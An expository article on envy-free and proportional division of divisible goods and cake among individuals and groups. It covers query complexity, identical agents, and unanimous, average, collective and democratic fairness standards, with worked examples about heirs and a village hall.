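# Envy-free and proportional division of goods among groups of agents

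## Divisible goods, allocations and the two fairness criteria

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who value them differently. According to *Knaster*, an article in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach began to think about the problem during the Second World War. Two standards of fairness have shaped the field since. A division among n recipients is proportional if each recipient values their own share at 1/n of the whole or more. It is envy-free if no recipient prefers someone else's share to their own.

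Most classical results concern individual recipients. Often, though, the recipient is a group, such as a family moving into a house or a department taking some floors of a shared building. The members of a group use one share together and may disagree about its value. The model and many of the proofs for division among groups come from division among individuals, which is the special case where every group has one member.

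### Three heirs and an estate

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo inherit 120,000 in money, an orchard and a meadow. Ada would as soon have the orchard as 150,000, and the meadow as 30,000, so the estate is worth 300,000 to her. Ben puts the orchard at 360,000 and the meadow at 120,000, for a total of 600,000. Cleo cares mostly for the meadow, which she puts at 200,000 against 80,000 for the orchard, and her total is 400,000. If we divide each heir's figures by that heir's total, the whole estate is worth exactly 1 to everyone:

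| Value to | Money | Orchard | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

This rescaling hides that the estate is worth twice as much to Ben as to Ada. It does not affect either fairness criterion, because both only compare each person's own values for different shares. Aziz (2026) likewise notes in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that multiplying all of an agent's values by a positive constant does not change any of her comparisons.

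In general there are n agents, m goods and k recipients. When the recipients are single agents, k equals n. Write V_i(g) for the value of the whole of good g to agent i, with the values of all m goods adding up to 1 for each agent. An allocation is a table of shares with a row for each recipient and a column for each good. The entry x(j, g) is the fraction of good g that recipient j gets. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, and every column adds up to 1, so the recipients between them get all of every good and no part of it twice. The row of recipient j is that recipient's bundle, X_j. Agent i values it at

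V_i(X_j) = V_i(1)·x(j, 1) + V_i(2)·x(j, 2) + … + V_i(m)·x(j, m).

Any such table is a fractional allocation. If all its entries are 0 or 1, each good goes whole to one recipient and the allocation is integral. The heirs have 27 integral allocations (three possible owners for each of three goods) but infinitely many fractional ones. In one fractional allocation, Ada gets all the money and a tenth of the orchard, Ben gets the rest of the orchard, and Cleo gets the meadow. Ada's bundle is worth 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 to her.

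The formula for V_i(X_j) rests on two assumptions. The first is that goods are uniform, so half of the orchard is worth half as much as all of it, whichever half it is. This holds for money but not for an orchard with its only well at the eastern end. The second is additivity, which means that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Additivity would fail if the meadow were worth more to an heir who also owned the orchard next to it. Uniformity is easier to drop than additivity, which nearly all the theory keeps.

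### Goods laid end to end

The literature calls a resource whose parts differ a cake, though the usual applications are land and time on a shared facility. The standard model is the interval from 0 to 1. Each agent i has an additive measure V_i on this interval, where V_i(a, b) is the value to agent i of the piece from a to b, and V_i(0, 1) = 1. Single points are worth nothing, so as a knife moves from left to right, the value of the part behind it rises continuously from 0 to 1. An agent can therefore always find a point that cuts off exactly a third of the cake, or any other fraction.

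A collection of m uniform goods is a special kind of cake. We can lay the goods end to end along the interval, giving each a segment of length 1/m, and set agent i's value density on the segment of good g to the constant m·V_i(g). The whole segment is then worth V_i(g) to her, and a tenth of it is worth a tenth of that. If the estate is laid out in the order money, orchard, meadow, Ada's density is 1.2, then 1.5, then 0.3. Any division of this cake gives a fractional allocation with the same values, where the share x(j, g) is m times the length of the part of segment g that recipient j holds.

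The translation also gives an upper bound on how many goods a division splits. Dividing the cake with c cuts leaves c + 1 intervals, each of which goes whole to one recipient. If no cut falls strictly inside a good's segment, the segment lies within one interval, so one recipient gets the entire good. Each cut can fall strictly inside at most one segment, so a division with c cuts splits at most c goods.

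In the allocation above, Ada holds the cake from 0 to 11/30, Ben from 11/30 to 2/3, and Cleo the rest. There are two cuts, but the heirs share only the orchard, because the cut at 2/3 falls on the boundary between orchard and meadow. The goods can be laid out in any order. With the meadow in the middle, the same allocation needs three cuts, and Ada's share falls into two separate intervals. The order doesn't affect the value of anyone's bundle, but it determines whether each share is connected, meaning that it is a single interval.

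Only some cakes can be converted into a finite list of uniform goods. If every agent's density is constant on each of finitely many stretches, one can cut the cake wherever any agent's density changes and treat each piece as a uniform good. This is not possible for a cake on which the densities vary smoothly. Results about cakes are therefore more general, and they also apply to uniform goods.

### Proportional and envy-free

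For single agents, an allocation is proportional if V_i(X_i) ≥ 1/n for every agent i. It is envy-free if V_i(X_i) ≥ V_i(X_j) for every pair of agents i and j. An agent can check proportionality knowing only her own bundle and the total, but she has to look at everyone's bundle to check envy-freeness.

It helps to write out what each agent thinks of each bundle. If Ada has the money and a tenth of the orchard, Ben the rest of the orchard and Cleo the meadow, the values are these:

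| Value to | Ada's bundle | Ben's bundle | Cleo's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Cleo | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Each diagonal entry is an agent's value for their own bundle. The allocation is proportional if every diagonal entry is at least 1/3, and envy-free if no entry exceeds the diagonal entry in its row. This allocation meets both criteria, though Ada values Ben's bundle exactly as much as her own.

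Envy-freeness implies proportionality. Each agent's values for the n shares add up to 1, because values are additive and the agents get everything. In an envy-free allocation, each agent values its own share at least as much as any other, so that share is worth at least the average, 1/n, to the agent.

With two agents, proportionality also implies envy-freeness. If V_1(X_1) is at least 1/2, then V_1(X_2) = 1 − V_1(X_1) is at most 1/2, so agent 1 does not envy agent 2. The same argument applies to agent 2.

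With three agents the converse fails, and the estate is an example. Suppose Ada gets the money, Ben the orchard and Cleo the meadow. Each agent holds one good, so the first table above lists each agent's value for every bundle. Ada values her share at 0.4, Ben his at 0.6 and Cleo hers at 0.5, all above a third, so the allocation is proportional. But Ada values Ben's orchard at 0.5 and envies him. Proportionality doesn't limit how unevenly the other agents share the rest, so an agent who values her own share at exactly 1/n may value a single other agent's share at (n − 1)/n.

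None of the 27 integral allocations is envy-free, and exactly one is proportional. If anyone but Ben holds the orchard, Ben has at most 0.4 and envies the holder, because he values the orchard at 0.6. If Ben holds it, Ada needs both the money and the meadow to match its value to her of 0.5, which leaves Cleo with nothing. A small transfer is enough to remove the envy from the proportional allocation. If Ben gives Ada a fraction t of the orchard, she values her share at 0.4 + 0.5t and his at 0.5 − 0.5t, so she stops envying him once t reaches 0.1.

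The proof that envy-freeness implies proportionality assumes that the whole cake is allocated and that no agent values it at more than the sum of its parts. If either assumption is dropped, the implication can fail. If some cake may be left unallocated, giving everyone nothing is envy-free but not proportional. If the whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, two agents may each value both pieces at a quarter of the whole, so neither envies the other, but neither gets the half that proportionality requires.

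### When fair allocations exist

When goods are uniform, an allocation that is both proportional and envy-free always exists. Giving each agent an equal share of every good, so that x(j, g) = 1/n throughout, makes all bundles identical and worth 1/n to every agent. But this is wasteful, since the heirs would get 0.33 each, while the allocation with the divided orchard gives them 0.45, 0.54 and 0.50. A market in which everybody has the same budget leads to allocations that are envy-free and leave no such improvement available. Equal splitting also cuts up every good, which is impractical when the goods are fields or houses.

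Cutting a cake into n pieces of equal length does not guarantee a proportional division, because the agents value parts of the cake differently. Banach and Knaster found a procedure that does, and Steinhaus published it in 1948. *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake* (Arndt, Moseley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as follows. Every agent marks the point at which the cake to the left is worth exactly 1/n to her. The agent with the leftmost mark takes the piece up to her mark and leaves. That piece is worth at most 1/n to everyone else, so the rest is worth at least (n − 1)/n to each of the remaining n − 1 agents. They repeat the step, again cutting off a piece worth 1/n of the original cake, until one agent remains and takes what is left. After n − 1 cuts, each agent has a single interval worth at least 1/n to her.

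On the estate, with the money, the orchard and the meadow in that order, Ada marks first, five sixths of the way through the money, and leaves with that part. Ben reaches his third halfway through the orchard, well before Cleo reaches hers, so he takes the rest of the money and half the orchard. Cleo gets the other half and the meadow, which together are worth 0.6 to her. Everyone values their own bundle at a third or more, but Ada values Cleo's bundle at 0.35 and her own at 0.33, and Ben values Cleo's at 0.5. The envy arises because an agent who leaves early has no say in how the others divide the remainder.

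Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall proved in 1980 that, for any number of agents, a cake has an envy-free division in which every agent gets one connected piece (Mackenzie and Suzuki 2026, *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*). Su (1999), in *Rental Harmony*, gave a more elementary proof along lines due to Forest Simmons, using a combinatorial lemma about labelled triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives. Su's version does not need additive values. It assumes that agents are hungry, meaning that they prefer any piece with some cake in it to an empty one, and that their preferences are closed, meaning that if an agent prefers, say, the third piece for every cut in a convergent sequence, she still prefers it at the limit.

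A connected division among n agents needs only n − 1 cuts. Together with the translation from goods to cake, the theorem therefore implies that any m uniform goods have an envy-free fractional allocation that splits at most n − 1 of them. In general, this bound cannot be lowered. If n agents have identical values and there are n − 1 equally valuable goods, a fair allocation must give each agent exactly 1/n of the total value, which is (n − 1)/n of the value of one good. No agent can then own a whole good, so all n − 1 goods must be split.

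When goods cannot be split, an envy-free or proportional allocation may not exist. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) gives the smallest example, in which two agents both want a single good. The agent who goes without gets less than half the total value and envies the other. In larger instances, it can be hard to tell whether a fair allocation of whole goods exists. If two agents have identical values for m goods, a proportional allocation exists only if the m values can be divided into two sets with equal sums. Deciding whether they can is the Partition problem, which is NP-complete, so no efficient general method for it is known. Amanatidis and colleagues note that the difficulty applies to both envy-free and proportional allocations. Much of the work on indivisible goods therefore uses approximate criteria, such as requiring that any envy disappear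 once one good is left out of the comparison.

Fractional allocations can also apply to a good that cannot be split, if x(j, g) is the probability that recipient j wins good g in a lottery. An envy-free allocation then gives a lottery in which no recipient envies another's chances before the draw. The loser of a coin toss for a house may still envy the winner afterwards.

### What it takes to find one

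An existence theorem doesn't give a method for finding the division. An arbitrary value measure can't be written down in full, so the standard model, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb, limits the person running the division to two kinds of query. In an evaluation query, an agent reports how much a given interval is worth to them. In a cut query, an agent reports how far a piece must extend from a given starting point to be worth a given amount to them. *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) distinguishes between finite protocols, which stop for every possible set of valuations, and bounded protocols, which have a limit on the number of queries that depends only on the number of agents.

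Proportional division takes relatively few queries. The Banach–Knaster procedure takes about n²/2 cut queries. In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz reduced this to the order of n log n by splitting both the cake and the agents into two halves at each step and handling the halves separately. According to Arndt and colleagues, later work showed that every deterministic protocol needs at least that order of queries, even if agents can receive disconnected pieces. If only cuts are counted, and not evaluations, a linear number is enough. Arndt and colleagues showed this in June 2026 with a protocol that uses on the order of n cuts and n² evaluations, refuting a conjecture by Even and Paz.

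Two agents can divide a cake into connected, envy-free pieces if one cuts it into what she regards as equal halves and the other chooses. *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* (Stromquist, 2008) proves that no finite protocol does this for three or more agents. Stromquist constructs sets of three measures for which every envy-free division has to cut at the same two points, x and y. Each agent values two of the pieces at t, which is above 1/3, and the third at s, which is below 1/3, and the low-value piece is different for each agent. The densities are so close that moving either cut makes at least two agents insist on the same piece or leaves a piece nobody will accept. If an agent's answer to a query falls on x or y, a slightly different set of measures always agrees with every answer so far but has its two cuts elsewhere. No finite number of queries is therefore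 guaranteed to find the cuts, just as no finite number of guesses is guaranteed to find an arbitrary real number when the only reply is "too high" or "too low".

A weaker requirement is ε-envy-freeness, under which no agent values another's piece at more than ε above her own. Mackenzie and Suzuki showed in November 2026 that for up to five agents, the number of queries needed to find a connected division of this kind grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε), and for five agents it is at most of order log²(1/ε). *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) independently gives an efficient algorithm for five agents, which works even if their values are not additive. For seven or more agents, Mackenzie and Suzuki proved that the number of queries is at least of order ε^(−1/3), so making ε a thousand times smaller multiplies this lower bound by ten.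 The case of six agents is open.

The other option is to let shares consist of several intervals, which makes exact envy-freeness achievable. Partial divisions are easy to make envy-free, because giving everyone nothing is envy-free, and envy-free divisions of different parts of the cake can be combined without creating envy. The difficulty is dividing the last remnant. The main tool for this is a relation that Aziz and others call domination. Ada dominates Ben when she values her bundle more than his by at least the value she places on the whole remnant. She would then not envy Ben even if he received all of it. Once every member of one set of agents dominates everyone outside it, the members of that set can leave, and the others divide the remnant among themselves.

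The first protocols of this kind were extremely slow. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published one in 1995 that always finishes, but with no bound on the number of queries. In 2016 Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first bounded protocol for any number of agents, with a bound of n^n^n^n^n^n. In September 2026 Ye and Bai reduced this to about 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n. A month later Mackenzie and Suzuki's *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (2026) gave a randomized protocol that needs roughly n³⁰ queries on average. In November Aziz gave a deterministic protocol that needs on the order of n⁶ log n queries.

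In December, Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that the number of queries a deterministic protocol needs for envy-free division is of order n³, with matching upper and lower bounds. Their protocol permanently settles each of the roughly n² comparisons between an agent and a bundle, using an average of order n queries for each. The lower bound holds even when all the agents' values are almost uniform. Deterministic protocols therefore need about n²/log n times as many queries for envy-freeness as for proportionality. Randomness might still narrow the gap, since the best lower bound that Aziz listed in November for randomised protocols is of order n².

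## Agents who receive the same bundle

The protocols for individuals give each agent a share that nobody else uses. When a family inherits a house, though, every member can use the whole house. Economists call this a club good, a term that James Buchanan popularized in 1965. A club good serves everyone in one group and nobody outside it, whereas a private good serves one person and a public good serves everybody.

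*Fair Cake-Cutting among Families* (Segal-Halevi and Nitzan, 2015) gives examples of groups whose members share a bundle. Families divide an inherited estate, and each family lives together on its plot. States divide a river, and each turns its stretch into a national park open to all its citizens. Groups divide the hours of a conference room, and everyone in a group attends its meetings. In *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (Gölz and Yaghoubizade, 2025), four siblings divide the weeks of the year at a coastal cottage they own. Anna prefers spring to summer because it is milder, but her husband Alex spends the same weeks there and may think that another family got better ones.

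This way of modelling a group assumes that there is no congestion and that the groups are fixed before the division starts. *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2020) states the first assumption explicitly. Under it, a member gets as much from a bundle in a family of ten as in a family of two. This is nearly true of information, which the paper mentions as a modern club good, but much less true of a kitchen. Without the second assumption, the problem would be easier, because people could sort themselves into groups by taste.

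The n agents form k groups, numbered 1 to k, and group j has n_j members, so n_1 + … + n_k = n. The table of shares now has k rows instead of n, and X_j is the bundle of group j. Each member i of group j values this bundle at the full V_i(X_j), not at V_i(X_j) divided by n_j. Splitting a group's bundle among its members is a different problem that needs its own definitions.

### What one member compares

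Both fairness criteria apply to one person at a time. Member i of group j finds the allocation proportional if

V_i(X_j) ≥ 1/k,

and envy-free if

V_i(X_j) ≥ V_i(X_l) for every other group l.

Two members of the same group can disagree about whether their shared bundle is fair, so fairness for groups also requires a rule for deciding when the group as a whole has been treated fairly.

Members of the same group cannot envy each other, because they hold the same bundle. Each agent therefore compares their bundle only with those of the other k − 1 groups, which makes n(k − 1) comparisons in total, instead of the n(n − 1) needed for individuals with separate shares. The links between the two criteria carry over from the individual case with k in place of n, so envy-freeness implies proportionality, and the two are equivalent when there are two groups.

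Suppose two groups share a village hall. Ana, Bela and Carl form a choir, and Dora paints alone. The two goods are the hall's seven mornings and its seven evenings each week, and the groups can split either good by taking different days.

| Value to | Group | Mornings | Evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | choir | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bela | choir | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Carl | choir | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dora | painter | 0.3 | 0.7 |

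With two groups, a division is proportional only if each agent values their own group's bundle at 1/2 or more. If the choir (Ana, Bela and Carl) takes the mornings and Dora takes the evenings, Ana and Bela value their bundle at 0.8 and Dora values hers at 0.7, but Carl values his at only 0.3 and envies Dora. Ana and Bela have more than they need, but they cannot compensate Carl because he can already use everything they have.

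Dora can make the allocation proportional and envy-free for everyone by giving the choir two of her evenings, each worth 0.1 to her and to Carl. Carl then has 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, Dora keeps 0.5, and Ana and Bela rise to about 0.86. Dora has lost 0.2 because of a disagreement inside the choir. Differences in taste between groups make division easier, since each group can take what the other cares less about, but differences within a group make it harder.

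### Group size and entitlements

The benchmark is one half for both the three-member choir and Dora, who is alone, because it depends on the number of groups, not their sizes. Bade and Segal-Halevi likewise define a family's fair share as the total endowment divided by the number of families.

The case for ignoring group size is that the members share club goods. One singer's use of the hall takes nothing from the other two, so a choir of three doesn't need three times as much of it as a soloist. Suppose the choir could claim three quarters of the hall because it has three quarters of the people. Carl and Dora have identical values, so an allocation that meets both claims must give Carl exactly 0.75 and Dora exactly 0.25. For example, the choir could have every morning and four and a half evenings a week. Carl would then get three times as much as Dora only because his group is larger. Similarly,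 Segal-Halevi and Nitzan argue that when k siblings inherit from their parents, each is entitled to 1/k of the estate regardless of family size, even if each heir consults the family when choosing a share.

There are also arguments for weighting groups by size. An evening is worth 0.1 each to Dora and Carl, and about 0.03 each to Ana and Bela, so more people gain if the choir has it. Taken alone, this argument goes too far, because adding up the members' values favours the choir for every morning and every evening and would leave Dora with nothing. Crowding is a better reason, since a family of eight needs more house than a couple. *Weighted Envy-Freeness Revisited* (2025) gives the number of members as a possible weight for a family when the goods are houses. Size can also stand in for payment. If all four people paid the same towards the hall, the choir paid for three quarters of it.

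Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, also suggest using a group's size as its weight when a single agent represents the whole group, and give the major ethnic groups of Singapore as an example. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021) point out in *Almost Envy-Freeness for Groups* that in a related model, the members divide the group's goods among themselves. A larger group then needs more goods because more people split them, a reason that doesn't apply when all members share the same bundle.

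The general solution is to give each group j an entitlement t_j, a positive fraction of the whole, with t_1 + … + t_k = 1. Equal entitlements are the case t_j = 1/k. Entitlements can depend on group size or on other factors. When families buy a holiday apartment together and divide the year, Segal-Halevi and Nitzan would base each family's entitlement on the money it put in. Chakraborty and colleagues mention closeness of kin in an inheritance and countries' differing claims to humanitarian aid. Garg, Narayan and Shen (2025), in *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division*, treat a group's weight and its number of members as separate quantities and use only the weight in their fairness criterion.

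With entitlements, member i of group j finds an allocation proportional if V_i(X_j) ≥ t_j, and envy-free if

V_i(X_j)/t_j ≥ V_i(X_l)/t_l for every other group l.

Envy-freeness still implies proportionality. For an agent i in group j, envy-freeness means that V_i(X_j)/t_j ≥ V_i(X_l)/t_l for every group l. Multiplying each inequality by t_l and adding them up over all the groups, including j, gives V_i(X_j)/t_j ≥ 1, because the entitlements add up to 1 and agent i values all the goods together at 1. So V_i(X_j) ≥ t_j, which is proportionality. Divisible goods can always be divided to meet both criteria, since giving each group j the fraction t_j of every good satisfies everyone.

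An agent can have weighted envy without wanting to swap bundles. Chakraborty and colleagues describe two agents with weights 3 and 1 who divide three equally valuable items. If the agent with weight 3 gets two of them, she has weighted envy because she has 2/3 of an item per unit of weight and the other agent has 1. But swapping would leave her with one item instead of two. Unequal weights also made fair allocations of whole goods rarer in their experiments and in those of *Weighted Envy-Freeness Revisited*. From here on, entitlements are equal unless stated otherwise.

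### Agents with identical values

Two agents have identical values if they assign the same value to every good after each agent's values are scaled so that all the goods together are worth 1. The consequences of having identical agents depend on which groups they belong to.

If Ana and Bela are in the same group and have the same value function V, they act as one agent. They use the same bundle X_j, so they value it equally, and they also value every other group's bundle equally. Bela therefore needs the same inequalities to hold as Ana does, and removing her from the group would not change which allocations are acceptable to all its members. Similarly, a group whose members all have the same value function behaves like a single person, however large it is. Bade and Segal-Halevi use this in an example where replacing each single person with a family of one hundred like-minded people changes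 nothing. The duplicates would matter only under a rule that counts votes or averages values.

A member whose tastes lie between those of two others adds no condition either. Suppose Eva joins the choir and values the mornings and the evenings at 0.5 each. Her value for any bundle is 0.4 times Ana's plus 0.6 times Carl's. For example, she values the mornings at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. If Ana and Carl both value the choir's bundle at least as much as Dora's, so does Eva. With only two goods, it is therefore enough to check two members of a group of any size, the one who values the mornings most and the one who values them least. With more goods, more members may need to be checked.

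If two identical agents with value function V are in different groups j and l, they must value the two groups' bundles equally in any envy-free division. The member of group j does not envy group l, so V(X_j) ≥ V(X_l). The member of group l does not envy group j, so V(X_l) ≥ V(X_j). Hence V(X_j) = V(X_l). This is why Carl and Dora each had to get a value of 0.5. Proportionality alone guarantees this equality only when there are two groups. With three groups, the bundles of j and l could be worth 1/3 and 2/3 under V and the remaining bundle 0, and both agents would still get at least a third.

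The argument does not assume additive preferences, so it holds for other kinds too. Bade and Segal-Halevi give an example in which a couple and two single people divide three units each of two goods. The husband and one of the single people both value y units of the first good and z units of the second at y^(1/3) · z^(2/3). In the fair allocation they compute, this single person gets about 0.654 units of the first good and 1.308 of the second, while the couple gets about 1.038 of each. The husband and this single person each value both bundles at about 1.038.

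If every group contains an agent with value function V, applying the previous argument to each pair of groups gives V(X_1) = … = V(X_k). These values add up to 1, so each of them is 1/k. Proportionality alone is enough here, because k numbers that are all at least 1/k and add up to 1 must all equal 1/k. With unequal entitlements, the same reasoning gives V(X_l) = t_l for each group l.

Copying an agent into every group therefore only adds inequalities, so an allocation that is fair after the copying was also fair before it. The converse fails, as the hall example shows. Without Carl, the choir could have the mornings and Dora the evenings, but adding Carl, a copy of Dora, to the choir rules that allocation out.

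Putting a copy of each of the n agents in each of the k groups turns the problem into exact division, in which every agent values every bundle at 1/k of the total value. An exact division is fair to everyone however the agents are grouped, because each agent values all the bundles equally. Dupré la Tour (2026), in *Bad News for Couples*, calls the copied agents consensus agents, and Manurangsi and Suksompong use the copying to derive bounds for groups from bounds for exact division.

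### Identical bundles

Being worth the same to one agent doesn't make two bundles the same, as the two men's bundles above show. When several copied agents must be satisfied at once, though, the bundles themselves may have to match. Suppose Ana's twin and Bela's twin start painting with Dora, so that both tastes are present in both groups. Let the choir have a fraction x of the mornings and y of the evenings. The two tastes then require

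0.8x + 0.2y = 0.5 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.5.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y, so both are 1/2. The groups must hold identical bundles, each with half of the mornings and half of the evenings. They could arrange this by taking alternate weeks. When there are more goods than copied value functions, other balanced allocations also exist.

Identical bundles can be unavoidable even without copies. In the example with the original four people, suppose Dora instead values the mornings and the evenings at 0.5 each, which puts her between Ana and Carl. By the calculation for Eva, whenever the choir's bundle is worth at least half to both Ana and Carl, it is also worth at least half to Dora. She needs it to be worth at most half, so it must be worth exactly half to her. This is possible only if it is also worth exactly half to Ana and Carl, so again x = y = 1/2. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan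 use the same argument for three families. A couple divides two strips of land with Bob and Esther, who are both single. One spouse values the strips equally, and the other values the first at seven times the second. Bob's ratio is two and Esther's is five, both between the spouses' ratios, so an envy-free division must give all three families the same share of each strip.

Gölz and Yaghoubizade note that fractional allocations can always meet such demands, because splitting every good equally works for groups just as it does for individuals. With whole goods, an equal split is usually impossible. Two groups receive separate sets of goods, which match only if the goods come in interchangeable copies, such as two identical chairs, or if both groups get nothing.

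The hall has four integral allocations, and none is fair under the original values. If one group takes everything, the other has nothing. If the choir takes the mornings, Carl has 0.3, and if it takes the evenings, Ana and Bela have 0.2. Carl and Dora alone rule out all four, because each bundle must be worth exactly half to them, and one good is worth 0.7. With many small goods, an equal split for one pair of identical agents may exist, but finding it is the Partition problem again. That split must also be equal under every other value function that agents in both groups share. For whole goods, Manurangsi and Suksompong therefore use a weaker standard, under which an agent may envy another group if removing at most c goods from that group's bundle would end the envy. Identical agents then no longer need bundles of exactly equal value, but for any two bundles, removing at most c goods from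 the one they value more must make it worth no more to them than the other.

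## Fairness when members of a group disagree

When the choir takes the mornings in the village hall and Dora takes the evenings, Ana, Bela and Dora each get well over half of the hall's value to them, but Carl gets only 0.3 of its value to him. Whether this is fair to the choir depends on how we combine its three members' opinions, and the literature has four main ways of doing so.

### Four standards

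An allocation is unanimously fair if every member of every group finds it fair. This gives unanimous proportionality or unanimous envy-freeness, depending on which criterion the members apply.

Average fairness gives each group a single value function, the mean of its members' value functions:

W_j(X) = (the sum of V_i(X) over all members i of group j) / n_j.

An allocation is average-proportional if W_j(X_j) ≥ 1/k for every group j, and average-envy-free if W_j(X_j) ≥ W_j(X_l) for every pair of groups j and l. Carl's value of 0.3 for the mornings is then acceptable, because the choir's mean value for them is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.63.

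Taking the mean is only one way to derive a group's preferences from its members' preferences. Bade and Segal-Halevi use the word aggregator for any complete and transitive ranking of bundles that places X at least as high as Y whenever every member finds X at least as good, and strictly higher if some member also strictly prefers X. Sums of the members' values with positive weights qualify, as does a rule that compares bundles by their value to the worst-off member, then to the next worst-off, and so on. The minimum alone does not qualify, because it ranks a bundle worth 1 to both spouses equal to one worth 1 to the husband and 5 to the wife. An allocation is aggregate-fair under a chosen set of aggregators if it is fair when each group is treated as one agent with its chosen ranking.

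Under the collective standard, a group prefers one bundle to another only if all its members weakly prefer it and at least one strictly does. If a husband values two bundles at 1 and 4, and his wife values them at 2 and 1, the couple has no collective preference between them. An allocation is collectively envy-free if no group collectively prefers another group's bundle to its own, so a group whose members disagree about another group's bundle does not count as envying it. For proportionality, the collective and unanimous standards are the same. Bade and Segal-Halevi require a group to collectively rank its bundle at least as high as an equal share of everything, which means that every member must do so.

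Under the fourth standard, an allocation is h-democratically fair, for a number h between 0 and 1, if at least a fraction h of the members of each group find it fair. Setting h = 1 requires unanimity, and h = 1/2 corresponds to a referendum in each group, where the division goes ahead only if at least half of every group approves. Segal-Halevi and Suksompong apply the same definition to goods that cannot be divided in *Democratic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (2017), where they look for the largest h that one can always guarantee.

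With three or more groups, a member counts as free of envy only if she envies no other group. A weaker test takes each rival group separately and counts the members who don't envy it. Suppose group 1 has three members, of whom one envies only group 2, another only group 3, and the last neither. Two thirds of the members don't envy group 2 and two thirds don't envy group 3, but only one third consider the allocation envy-free.

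### One cake, three cuts

Segal-Halevi and Nitzan compare the standards on a cake made of four segments. Alice, Bob and Chana form one family, and David, Esther and Frank form the other.

| Value of | Alice | Bob | Chana | David | Esther | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Segment 2 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Segment 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
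| Segment 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

Everyone values the whole cake at 96, so a proportional share is worth 48. There are two families, so proportionality and envy-freeness coincide for each person and also for the family means. Alice's family takes the left part of the cake and David's family the right part. The cut can fall after the first, second or third segment:

| Cut after | Alice, Bob, Chana (mean) | David, Esther, Frank (mean) | Unanimous | Average | Democratic, h = 1/2 |
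|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 60, 50, 10 (40) | 93, 93, 93 (93) | no | no | yes |
| Segment 2 | 90, 90, 90 (90) | 90, 90, 90 (90) | yes | yes | yes |
| Segment 3 | 93, 93, 93 (93) | 30, 30, 90 (50) | no | yes | no |

With the cut after segment 1, Alice and Bob outvote Chana, but her loss pulls the family mean below 48. With the cut after segment 3, Frank's 90 lifts his family's mean to 50, although David and Esther each get only 30. Therefore, neither average fairness nor democratic fairness at h = 1/2 implies the other. All three cuts are collectively envy-free, because each family has at least one member who strictly prefers the family's own share.

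If each person's value is spread evenly within a segment, the cut can also fall inside one. Measuring its position from 0 at the left end to 4 at the right end, one can work out the range of cuts that each standard allows:

| Standard | Allowed cut positions |
|---|---|
| Unanimous | 1.475 to 2.7 |
| Average | 1.16 to 3.04 |
| Democratic, h = 1/2 | 0.96 to 2.7 |
| Collectively envy-free | between 0.8 and 3.47, endpoints excluded |

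Chana sets the left end of the unanimous range because she doesn't reach 48 until almost halfway through segment 2. David and Esther set the right end.

### How the standards are ordered

Unanimous fairness implies the other three standards. If every member values the bundle at 1/k or more, their mean value is also at least 1/k, and all of them would vote that the bundle is fair. Bade and Segal-Halevi prove the stronger result that an allocation is unanimously fair exactly when it is aggregate-fair under every choice of aggregators.

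One direction follows from the definition, since every aggregator has to respect agreement. For the other direction, suppose that one member of a group envies another group. The sum of the members' values, with the envious member's values multiplied by a large number, is an aggregator. If the number is large enough, the group as a whole envies the other group under this aggregator. With the cut after segment 3, counting David twice lowers his family's weighted mean to (2 × 30 + 30 + 90)/4 = 45, which is below the fair share of 48. Weights can also make an unfair division fair. With the cut after segment 1, counting Alice three times raises her family's weighted mean to (3 × 60 + 50 + 10)/5 = 48. Whether either cut satisfies average fairness therefore depends on giving the members equal weight.

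Bade and Segal-Halevi show that an allocation is collectively envy-free exactly when it is envy-free under at least one choice of aggregators. If a group collectively prefers another group's bundle, every aggregator must rank that bundle higher, so none can remove the envy. Conversely, if no group collectively prefers another group's bundle, we can construct an aggregator for each group that removes the envy. For each member, measure how much better or worse each bundle is than the group's own. A bundle's score is the sum of these differences plus α times the smallest of them, where α is a positive number. This score respects agreement, and the group's own bundle scores 0. Any other group's bundle either leaves all members indifferent, and so scores 0, or is worse for at least one member. In the second case the smallest difference is negative, so a large enough α brings the score down to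 0 or below.

The minimum in this score is necessary. Suppose there are three groups, and a husband values his own group's bundle at 0.3 and the other two at 0.6 and 0.1. His wife values the same bundles at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The couple has no collective envy, because the spouses disagree about both of the other bundles. But no weighted sum of their values is free of envy. To avoid envying the second group, the couple must give the husband at most 40% of the weight, and to avoid envying the third it must give him at least 60%. Adding half of the smallest difference to the plain sum removes the envy.

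The same couple shows how weak collective envy-freeness is, since each spouse envies somebody and each has less than a third. An aggregator that removes envy may not be one the group would have chosen beforehand, because it is constructed from the allocation it is meant to justify.

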